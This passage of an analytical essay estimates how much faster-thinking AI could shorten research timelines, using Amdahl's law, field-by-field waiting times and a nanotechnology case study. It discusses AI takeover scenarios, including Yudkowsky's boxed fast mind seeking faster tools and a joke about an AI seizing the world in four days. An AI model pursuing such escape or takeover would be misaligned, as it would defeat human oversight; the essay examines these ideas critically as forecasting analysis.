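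These results apply to tasks of under five minutes, which paid volunteers did with a 2024 model. Even in the smaller study, AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it can save hours on a long report. But the experiments show that people can watch a machine do its part almost instantly and still misjudge how long the whole job takes. A forecaster who has seen an AI system write a page in seconds could easily make the same mistake about a research programme.

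### Pictures of a faster mind

One way to avoid the time-saving bias is to state speed as a pace, the time it takes to cover a fixed distance. Peer and Gamliel (2013) argue in *Pace yourself* that people go wrong because they don't notice that the same increase in speed saves less time when the starting speed is higher. Their participants made better estimates of journey times and of the time saved when given the pace in minutes. The Spectator's *Why driving at 80mph won't save you time* (2025) shows a dial based on this work, the "paceometer", with miles per hour on the inside and pace around the edge.

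The pace of thinking is the physical time that one year of thought takes, shown in the second column of the conversion table. Raising s from 1 to 10 cuts this time from 365 days to 36.5, a saving of 328 days. Raising s from 10 to 100 cuts it to 3.7 days, a saving of 33. Pace is less helpful for judging how much thought a period can hold. An hour and half a minute both sound short, but a week holds 170 years of thought at the first pace and 19,000 at the second.

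Other aids are meant to make a large speedup easier to imagine. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes one in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He had found that when people heard a story about AI destroying humanity, they thought of a way to prevent that particular scenario and stopped worrying. So he began asking them to imagine AI systems that think and act 10 million times faster than people. In one calendar year, the systems would live through 10 million years, surrounded by humans who seemed as still as plants. Critch then showed a slow-motion video in which people hardly move.

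Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people and showed half of them the video. Everyone seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the video spent longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This informal trial, which relied on Critch's impressions, suggests that the video holds people's attention, but it doesn't show that their beliefs became more accurate.

The video is also a poor guide to the numbers. One of Critch's readers pointed out that the camera recorded 1,300 frames a second and the video played at 50, which makes it 26 times slower than life, rather than the 100 times that readers had understood. Its two minutes therefore show a train taking 4.6 seconds to stop. Slowed down 10 million times, the same scene would last about a year and a half. Viewers probably underestimate even the slowing they see, since *Time and video speed perception* found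 that people judge slow-motion clips to be closer to normal speed than they are.

A more serious objection is that the comparison speeds up actions along with thoughts. One reader gave the example of an AI system trying to fly a military drone 100 times faster than usual. A moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the drone would need at least 10,000 times as much energy. It would have to gain that energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power. Existing drones can't do this, however quickly the AI system thinks. Another reader noted that an AI system that needs people's help would have to wait for them to answer.

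Other readers replied that speed would still be a great advantage. A fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. It could consider every sentence from several angles and check the facts before the other person noticed a pause. Both replies are reasonable, but they describe a mind that makes better use of human-speed conversations, not a civilisation that lives through 10 million years while people stand still. Some readers thought 10 million was far too high, and one suggested the argument would mostly hold at 100.

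In Yudkowsky's example, a mind running a million times faster than a human's gets through the 24 centuries from Socrates to Turing in 21 hours. The conversion is correct, and the example has the advantage of referring only to thought, but it doesn't tell us how much of that history a fast mind could repeat in a day. It is easy to misread because people remember what humanity achieved in those centuries, and much of that came from work with ships, telescopes, printing presses and laboratories. Millions of people also contributed to it, whereas a speedup by itself gives one mind a very long time to think.

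Yudkowsky knew that a fast mind might have to wait for slow physical work. He preferred to picture it as a whole civilisation thinking at high speed inside a box with a slow internet connection, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. Its members could do little in the outside world at first, but they would use every message they could send to get faster tools. In a joke about the same situation, an AI system takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins to arrive, which implies a speedup of about 1.8 million times. The joke is a better guide than the slow-motion video because it speeds up only the machine's thoughts, not its deliveries.

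## Separating thinking from waiting

The proteins in that joke take four days to arrive however fast the machine thinks. Most research projects contain similar waits, and we can allow for them with a rule from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed large computers at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, which limits the gain for the whole program. This rule, known as Amdahl's law, applies equally well to research.

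Let T be the quoted timeline, f the thinking share, s the speedup, and w the factor by which people manage to shorten the waiting. Then

new timeline = T × (f/s + (1 − f)/w)

The bridge takes seven days of thought and three of soil testing, so T is ten days and f is 0.7. If w = 1, the soil test still takes three days. A machine with a speedup of 7 would finish in 1 + 3 = 4 days, and a machine that thought instantly would still need three.

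The table applies the formula to the two example forecasts, again with w = 1.

| Quoted timeline | Thinking share (f) | Waiting time | At s = 10 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.9 | 2 years | 3.8 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 10 years | 11 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2000 years | 0.9 | 200 years | 380 years | 202 years | 200 years |
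| 2000 years | 0.999 | 2 years | 202 years | 4 years | 2 years |

For very fast minds, the arrival date depends mostly on the total waiting time and hardly at all on the quoted number of years. A 2000-year technology with two years of waiting arrives at almost the same time as a 20-year technology with two years of waiting. If half of the 20-year forecast is waiting, the 2000-year technology in the bottom row arrives first once s passes about 250.

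Thinking and waiting take equal time when s = f/(1 − f), which is 9 for f = 0.9 and 999 for f = 0.999. Speeding up thought beyond that point can shorten the project by at most half. Existing AI systems, at roughly 10 times human speed, would already be past that point on a project with f = 0.9.

In a long forecast, a tiny error in f can change the waiting time by many years. Lowering f from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the waiting in a 2000-year forecast from two years to 20. Nobody can judge a percentage that finely, so it is better to list the waits and add up their lengths in years, which a forecaster must be able to do anyway to know f.

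### Estimating the thinking share

A step in a project counts as waiting if it would take just as long even if everyone involved thought instantly. Time when several waits overlap counts only once, because the longest chain of dependent steps determines how long the project takes.

Timesheets can overstate how much time faster thinking would save. Suppose a biologist grows cells for six weeks, then spends two weeks analysing the results and planning the next experiment. Thinking takes two of the eight weeks, or 25%. But if the biologist does the analysis while another batch is growing, the growth time alone determines how long each cycle takes. Faster thinking would then save no time, even though the biologist spends just as many hours thinking.

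Many steps are hard to classify as thinking or waiting. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expects AI to bring dramatic improvements where intelligence or basic automation is the limit, modest ones in mixed work, and very little improvement at truly physical bottlenecks. Suppose a 20-year forecast contains eight years of thinking, six of mixed work and six of physical waiting. Counting all the mixed work as thinking gives f = 0.7, and counting it all as waiting gives f = 0.4. The shortest possible timeline is therefore between six and 12 years.

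Theoretical mathematics has the largest share of thinking time. Its main delay is checking, which can be slow when people do it. A panel of referees spent about four years checking Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. But checking is also thinking, so it speeds up if fast minds or computers do it.

Most tests of ordinary software take seconds to hours, but AI research also depends on experiments that occupy large numbers of chips for weeks. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought these experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could get many more insights from the same chips by designing better experiments and running them at smaller scales. The overall pace might be 2 to 20 times faster. If we treat abundant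 labour as instant thought, those factors imply a thinking share between 0.5 and 0.95.

Many delays in laboratory biology come from the organisms themselves. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, and many human cells take about a day. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that cell growth and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, and animal experiments months or more. Research on ageing is slower still, since a laboratory mouse lives for two years or longer.

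High-energy physicists have to wait for their instruments. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and first sent a beam around it in September 2008. In July 2012, it announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. Some of the construction time went into design and working out why parts had failed, so not all of it was waiting.

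Clinical trials probably have the lowest share of thinking time. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the first phase of testing typically lasts several months, the second several months to two years, and the third one to four years. Even in an emergency, waiting takes far longer than design. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after they had the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised the vaccine 11 months later, on 18 December. A faster designer could have saved at most two days, though the quick design relied on years of earlier research and the 11 months that followed also included plenty of thought.

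| Field | A typical slow step | Thinking share (f) | Shortest time for 20 years of such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical mathematics | Checking a proof: up to several years if people do it | about 0.99 | 10 weeks |
| Software and AI research | Large computing experiments: weeks | 0.5 to 0.95 | 1 to 10 years |
| Laboratory biology | Animal experiments: months or more | 0.3 to 0.7 | 6 to 14 years |
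| High-energy physics | Building a large collider: about 14 years | 0.2 to 0.5 | 10 to 16 years |
| Clinical trials | A final-phase trial: 1 to 4 years | 0.05 to 0.2 | 16 to 19 years |

The range for software comes from Forethought's interviews. The other shares are rough guesses based on the lengths of the slow steps, and a particular project could easily fall outside them. Many technologies also pass through several fields, and the waits add up. A new drug, for example, needs both laboratory biology and trials.

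### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky has suggested that a quick way to find out what limits a laboratory is to check whether it runs all night, with researchers sometimes idle while they wait for results. If everyone goes home at five o'clock, the people are limiting the work, not the instruments, and researchers who never ate or slept could speed it up at least threefold.

The arithmetic supports a gain of about that size. A laboratory that opens from nine to five on weekdays uses 40 of the week's 168 hours, so running continuously would give it 4.2 times as many. Once the instruments are always busy, faster researchers could still help by choosing better experiments, but they couldn't get any more hours out of the equipment. We can therefore infer little from this argument about what a speedup of 1,000 would achieve.

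It also overlooks the work that continues when nobody is in the building, such as cells dividing in the incubator and mice ageing. When work does stop at night, it may be because nobody is there to load the samples, a problem that faster thinking wouldn't solve without robots. Some scientists also reply that their laboratories already run all night, with staff working shifts to look after the equipment.

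Automated laboratories remove the need for manual work, which makes the remaining limits easier to see. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes new materials. Its researchers know what a sample is like before and after baking, but not what happens during it. A new furnace system will let them follow the reaction as it happens, so they can learn more from each run, but the baking will take just as long.

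Other delays come from queues and paperwork. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes how Capable, an AI drug-discovery company, sped up its animal experiments. It built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the speedup to these changes rather than to the AI. None of these delays could be seen from a laboratory's opening hours, so asking researchers what they are waiting for during the day is more informative.

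### Waiting for signals and for people

Even a mind that needs no laboratory has to wait for messages. A signal that travels 40,000 kilometres, once round the world, takes 0.13 seconds at the speed of light and about 0.2 seconds in optical fibre. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, those delays last 37 hours and more than two days of subjective time, respectively. They barely affect a mind running at 100 times human speed.

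| Wait | Physical time | Subjective time at s = 100 | At s = 10,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal round the world by fibre | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| *E. coli* dividing once | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 139 days | 38 years |
| Expert reviewing a GDPval task | 109 minutes | 7.6 days | 2.1 years | 207 years |
| Animal experiment | 3 months | 25 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

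A million-fold mind with parts on several continents would therefore work more like a group of colleagues who write to one another by post than like a single thinker. Consulting people would be much slower. If it asked an expert to review a piece of work, two centuries of thought could pass before the expert replied.

A fast mind can use a long subjective wait to prepare. With 25 years to think during an animal experiment, it could work out what to do after every likely result. That might reduce the number of experiments it needs, but it wouldn't shorten any of them.

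### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he supposes that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and expects that not much would happen the next day. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting the data takes experiments on living things, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than nature, but researchers still have to check them against real cells and atoms in calendar time.

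Kelly suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science. If f were 0.3, no speedup in thinking could make research more than about 1.4 times as fast. But Kelly also says readers needn't worry about such a transformation in their lifetimes, which doesn't follow from the argument. Suppose a cure for ageing is 200 years away at human speed, and a tenth of that time is waiting. Minds that thought fast enough would have it in about 20 years. Experiments rule out a cure the next day, but many people alive now could still expect to see one.

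The most detailed reply, *Think Twice* (2013), questions how many experiments science needs. People have often had all the pieces of an invention for centuries without putting them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze model of the heavens with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and nothing as complex appeared for another 1,400 years. People can also draw correct conclusions from very little data. In one experiment, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels. A better mind might therefore need only ten experiments to learn what a weaker one learns from a thousand.

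*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when invention seems to have run three or four times as fast as before, although the physical processes behind the experiments had not changed. The wartime example is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers had already begun work on radar and jet engines in the 1930s. The examples from antiquity are better evidence, but we notice them only because we now know what people missed, and we can't use them to estimate how many discoveries are hidden in the data we have now.

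Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on their book's website, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They say more and better thinking can often replace a test, because earlier observations already contain the answer. Their example is AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. When a test is unavoidable, an AI system could look for a faster one or run many at once.

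This reply works best in engineering, where people know the relevant laws well enough to build a reliable simulation. Cells are harder to simulate. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose functions nobody knows. Biologists can't predict what a combination of mutations will do to it, so nobody can yet write a simulation to replace the experiments.

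### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly criticises. He doubts that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days, but he also doubts that real-world delays would leave it with little to add. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world runs at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
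- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, as AI systems find new experimental methods and build better instruments. He estimates that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

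Amodei bases the estimate on an argument about where progress in biology comes from. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of it. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

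The CRISPR example is less convincing than it sounds, because much of the 25-year delay was a wait for data. Researchers noticed the unusual repeated DNA in 1987 but didn't know it belonged to an immune system. They began to suspect this around 2005, when they found that parts of it matched viral DNA, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007.

Amodei estimates a tenfold gain from AI that runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. If waiting times stay the same, the formula gives that gain at s = 100 only with a thinking share of 0.91. At s = 10, it requires a share of 1, which means no waiting at all. Neither share is plausible for laboratory biology. With a share of 0.5 and s = 100, the waiting has to become about five times shorter. So besides faster thinking, the estimate relies on better ideas, more experiments running in parallel, and fewer rounds of trial and error.

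Amodei is open to 1000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one year, even though 1000 years in 10 is the same hundredfold gain. The total time matters because each experiment takes a minimum time, and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce. If five rounds of year-long animal experiments have to follow one another, they fit into ten years but not into one, however many laboratories take part. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about manufacturing, where a process with a million consecutive steps would take far too long. At one minute per step, it would take almost two years.

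Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty for Amodei's schedule. He replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs that work very well get through trials much faster, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic. The Covid-19 vaccines support this. He also says regulators could arguably have approved them in about two months, which would have meant accepting less evidence of safety. The FDA wanted two months of observation after the last dose for at least half of the participants, and the doses were three or four weeks apart.

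### Economists' weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. They compare production to a chain, in which strengthening the other links doesn't help if one remains weak. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017, and argued that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula of this kind for AI research:

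Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, L is the amount of thinking, K is the computing power available for experiments, and a is the weight given to experiments. ρ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. When ρ is negative, both are essential, and adding more thinking while K stays fixed raises the pace only toward a ceiling.

Amdahl's law is the special case ρ = −1, with thinking sped up by L = s, waiting shortened by K = w, and a = 1 − f. If experiments and thinking have equal weight and K = 1, research can then go at most twice as fast. With the same weights and K but ρ = −0.2, the value used in the compute-bottleneck article's example, the ceiling is 32 times, though the pace approaches it slowly. A hundred times as much thinking gives six times the progress, and a million times as much gives 24.

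The best evidence for weak links is that computing has become billions of times cheaper without causing a comparable jump in economic growth. Much of the economy consists of tasks that computers couldn't do, and those tasks came to limit how fast it could grow. But AI can take over many of them, including deciding which experiments to run, which leaves fewer weak links.

The value of ρ is also very uncertain. Economists estimate it from industries in which labour and equipment changed gradually, and a value that fits a doubling of labour may not fit a millionfold increase. Over a longer period, researchers can redesign the process around the scarce input, as Forethought's interviewees expected them to do with chips. A forecaster can allow for this uncertainty by using Amdahl's law for the slow case and a value of ρ closer to zero for the fast case.

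### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, place the longest waits after the research is over. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that this forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, because people still have to learn to use a new technology, and organisations and laws still have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

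Access to a technology is also a poor measure of its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites estimates that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they describe the first years of adoption better than the present.

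Slow adoption can also delay invention. Narayanan argues that AI can no longer improve much by learning from the internet and has to learn from practice, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Including adoption can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a technology needs 20 years of research with f = 0.9, followed by 20 years to spread. Extremely fast minds would finish the research and produce the first working example in two years, but the technology would still take 22 years to become common.

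Some technologies don't need wide adoption to matter. A single laboratory or government can use a new weapon, and an AI company can use its own inventions to do more research without waiting for the rest of the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that self-improving AI could produce a break with the past, and defends the framework only up to that point. But he doesn't expect any laboratory result to suddenly put everyone out of work.

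The delays after invention aren't fixed either. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises people who point to clinical trials as the bottleneck in medicine and end the discussion there. They want researchers to then ask whether drug testing could become faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Faster testing would raise w, which matters more than any further increase in s once waiting takes up most of the timeline.

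## Asking whether the waiting can be shortened: molecular nanotechnology

Nobody can measure w, the factor by which people shorten the waiting, for a technology that doesn't exist yet, but we can list the ways to shorten its waits and ask how far each could go. Molecular nanotechnology is a good test because people who accept that very fast minds are possible still disagree about how soon those minds could build it. Some expect it to take about a week, and others expect years or decades.

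### Building by placing molecules

Eric Drexler proposed building things with tiny machines that put molecules in place one at a time. This is called mechanosynthesis, because mechanical positioning decides which chemical bonds form. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to making a LEGO model by shaking a bag of bricks. Living cells have more control, because their ribosomes join small molecules called amino acids in a set order to make proteins. That is like assembling the model from ready-made sections, whereas Drexler's machines would place each brick separately.

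Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) includes a design for a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, compared with around 10,000 in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Drexler also calculated that molecular factories could copy themselves about once an hour. At that rate, one factory would become a billion in 30 hours, so nearly all the difficulty lies in making the first one.

The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could make it. He argued that a tool would have to control too many atoms at once, and that a reactive fragment would stick to the tool when it should come off. Drexler replied that the tools would hold small groups of atoms by ordinary chemical bonds, and that a well-designed tool would make the right bond break at the right moment.

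### What laboratories have achieved

For a long time, almost all the work on molecular nanotechnology was theoretical. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months, the team had produced a few blurred images and gave up on diamond, the preferred building material. Individual forecasts were more optimistic than the Collaboration's. In the mid-1990s, Drexler gave a rough date of 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

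Experiments have recently made progress. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that works with Freitas and Merkle, uses an unusual version of the scanning tunnelling microscope. A normal one moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and maps the atoms by measuring an electric current. CBN instead moves a flat piece of silicon over tall molecules standing on another surface. Each molecule serves as a tip and can also add atoms to the silicon or remove atoms from it. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic summary in a cryonics newsletter, these tools removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

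Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the tools to add carbon. They first made two reactive spots on the silicon by removing hydrogen. Then they repeatedly moved the silicon towards a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer and taking an image each time, until the pair transferred to the silicon. It landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. They also attached a second pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so the chance that all four work is about 70%.

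A tool's design can greatly affect its reliability. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

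These results answer Smalley's objection for a few reactions on one material, but they are still a long way from a factory. The experiments need a near-perfect vacuum and temperatures of −196°C or below, and someone has to find a fresh molecule for each transfer. Drexler's gears would take 1,750 transfers at two atoms each. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, each transfer would have to succeed 99.96% of the time, unless the machine could find and repair its errors. Blue and colleagues repaired one kind of error by removing loose silicon atoms left on the surface.

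A computational physicist who reviewed the field in 2023, before these experiments, described nanotechnology as about 20 years away from being "20 years away", and expected it to take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all. The physicist noted that nobody had placed even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond. CBN has now placed many pairs on silicon, so the 60-year estimate may be somewhat too long, but most of the work the physicist described is still undone.

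### A week, mostly spent waiting

In the 2008 chapter that used the millionfold speedup, Yudkowsky imagined that such a fast mind might have a first, crude form of nanotechnology about a week, in physical time, after it became able to work out how proteins fold. It would spend most of that week waiting for materials it had ordered. Yudkowsky remarks that a week "sounds fast to a human with 200Hz neurons" but is far longer for the AI. The later joke about waiting 20,000 subjective years for proteins rests on the same reasoning.

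Yudkowsky called the scenario just one person's idea and thought a fast mind might find a quicker way. But a mind might also need more than one delivery. A week is enough if the first materials work as planned. If the mind mainly learns from each delivery what was wrong with the last design, ten rounds take ten weeks and a hundred take almost two years, however fast it thinks in between. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many experiments the mind would need.

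Yudkowsky and Soares still hold a version of this view. They consider developing nanotechnology mainly a matter of thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long, though they say their book's argument doesn't depend on it. We can check the claim against four ways of shortening the wait: learning more from existing data, simulating instead of testing, running experiments in parallel, and building smaller and faster apparatus.

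### Learning more from existing data

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a civilisation could learn from very little data. It takes place in a world where potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half they have sent about four million bits, which form a single picture from a universe with different physics. Further pictures arrive ten years apart. People develop equations for how objects in the other universe move, and by the fifth picture these equations predict almost exactly what will arrive.

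Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one possible theory. But near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the apple's fall by only about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The superintelligence could think of the theory but couldn't tell from the video whether it was true. Nanotechnology has a similar problem, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms but still need to know how a particular tool behaves on a particular surface.

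The benefit of better inference is also limited. According to the story, one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose only one of a billion designs works. A researcher who rules out a quarter of the remaining designs with each yes-or-no test needs 72 tests to find it. A perfect reasoner who rules out half each time needs 30 and finishes 2.4 times as fast. Measurements that reveal more than a yes or no would speed up both researchers.

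Critics also doubt that the existing data are good enough. In one online debate, a critic told Yudkowsky that published results on nanoscale effects come from different laboratories with different equipment and technicians. A superintelligence could list every explanation that fits such noisy results and still not know which was right. Some practical problems are unlikely to appear in published results, so a theorist could easily miss them. Moriarty's team, for example, had trouble with diamond partly because it is so hard. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back.

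Another participant in these debates imagined a team of human scientists with a billion years, limited computing power and almost no experiments, and gave them about a 40% chance of working out nanotechnology. That is a high estimate for work done almost entirely by thinking, but a mind running a million times as fast as a person would still need a thousand calendar years to do a billion years of thinking. A mind that was also much cleverer than the scientists might need less.

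### Simulating instead of testing

Simulation could replace experiments if it were accurate and fast enough, but in chemistry it is often neither. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly except for very small systems, so they use approximations. The most popular one, density functional theory, usually takes eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. A more accurate method that chemists often use as a standard takes 128 times as long. Going from 100 atoms to the 3,500 in Drexler's gears would multiply the computing time by about 43,000 with density functional theory and by 64 billion with the more accurate method. Researchers get around this by simulating only the atoms near the reaction accurately, which introduces its own errors.

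High-quality calculations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and a fast mind has to wait for them just as it waits for an experiment. If a two-week calculation replaces a six-week experiment, w is 3. The mind could raise w further by finding better approximations or using more computers.

The CBN experiments show how small errors can matter. When the tool pulls away from the surface, the carbon pair is bonded to germanium on one side and silicon on the other, and it stays where the bond is stronger. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds in similar small molecules and found a difference of only about 1%, with the tool's bond slightly stronger. In the experiments, the pair nearly always stayed on the surface. A fuller simulation of the tool pulling away reproduced this result, but Blue and colleagues warn that the small difference in bond strength and the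 limits of their model make it hard to predict what a reaction will produce.

Earlier simulations of a similar tool, meant for building diamond, gave conflicting results. In one, the tool failed to leave its carbon pair on the surface four times out of five, while in a later one it succeeded every time. A designer couldn't be sure which was right without an experiment.

Protein structure prediction is a good example of computation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022, the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Looking up one of these predictions can save a biologist months of work.

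AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 that biologists had measured over some 50 years, and from the sequences of related proteins, rather than by simulating the physics of folding. Nanotechnology has no comparable collection of data. The two CBN papers from 2026 give counts for about 700 attempts, all on silicon. A fast mind could learn from a larger collection, but someone would have to do the experiments first.

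Researchers who know a protein's shape also still need laboratory work to find out what it does in a cell, how it moves and whether a drug that binds to it will help patients. People who design new proteins have to make and test them, and many of the designs fail. Yudkowsky's week began when the mind could work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold has largely solved the shape-prediction part of that problem, and nanotechnology has not followed. This shows how much work is left after that step, though it doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold can't plan a research programme.

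### Running experiments in parallel

A laboratory with a hundred microscopes can run a hundred experiments at once. This is most useful for experiments that researchers have to repeat many times, such as tests of a tool's reliability. After 163 successes in a row, the silicon-removing tool might still fail in almost 2% of attempts. To be confident that a tool fails less than 0.04% of the time, as Drexler's gears would require, researchers would need about 7,500 successes in a row. With a hundred microscopes, each would need to make only 75 of those attempts.

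As with Amodei's rounds of animal experiments, extra equipment can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Cowie and colleagues had to put down one carbon pair before they could attach another to it. With more microscopes, they could have tried many versions of the first step at once and continued with the best one, but they still couldn't have started the second step until the first was done.

A participant in the debate over the 2023 review expected a significant share of nanotechnology experiments to form chains like this. Sometimes an experiment needs the product of an earlier one, and sometimes the results are too noisy to show how two parts will interact. The first machines would probably break down often and need very pure materials, so engineers would go through several generations before they had a useful one. A hundred microscopes would also take time to build and install.

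### Building smaller and faster apparatus

Hanson's tiny body for an emulation applies the general rule that small things can move faster than large ones. A moving part's natural frequency, the rate at which it swings or vibrates by itself, is inversely proportional to its size. If a robot arm a metre long takes a second to make a movement, a copy a thousandth of the size could make it in a millisecond. To keep up with a mind running at a million times human speed, the arm would have to be about a thousandth of a millimetre long, the size of a small bacterium.

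Machines this small already exist in living things. Kinesin, a protein that carries loads inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Smaller containers also shorten the wait, because the time molecules take to spread through a still liquid grows with the square of the distance. Molecules cross a container a tenth as wide in a hundredth of the time.

Measurement doesn't speed up in the same way. The CBN microscope can run on a current of 10 trillionths of an ampere, about 62 million electrons a second. Because electrons arrive at random, it takes about 10,000 of them to measure the current to within 1%. An image of 500 by 500 points at that accuracy therefore takes at least 40 seconds, however small the microscope is. For a mind running at a million times human speed, that is about 15 months. A stronger current or a rougher image would shorten the wait, but both have limits. Cells and chemical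 reactions also take their usual time, whatever the size of the instrument.

The bigger difficulty is that a fast mind would have to build its first small machines with large, slow ones. Yudkowsky argued that once the mind had fast machines of its own, later events would happen at its speed instead of ours. That may be right, but until it has those machines, which would remove most of the waiting, it has to rely on ordinary laboratories and suppliers.

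### Thirty years or a few days

The debate over the 2023 review was mainly about how much AI could shorten this early stage. Drexler thought that human scientists could develop nanotechnology within a lifetime if they made a great effort. One participant described Yudkowsky's view as Drexler's plus the assumption that superintelligences would do research thousands of times faster, which turns "thirty years" into "a few days". Another participant doubted that AI would speed up the work more than tenfold, because so many of the steps don't depend on intelligence.

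The physicist expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because experiments run by people would go at a human pace and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. A reader replied that people following an AI system's instructions could work faster than usual, and that an automated laboratory might take only a year or two. The reader gave around a 50% chance that a million superintelligences could build some kind of powerful molecular factory within a few years, but called the number a wild guess.

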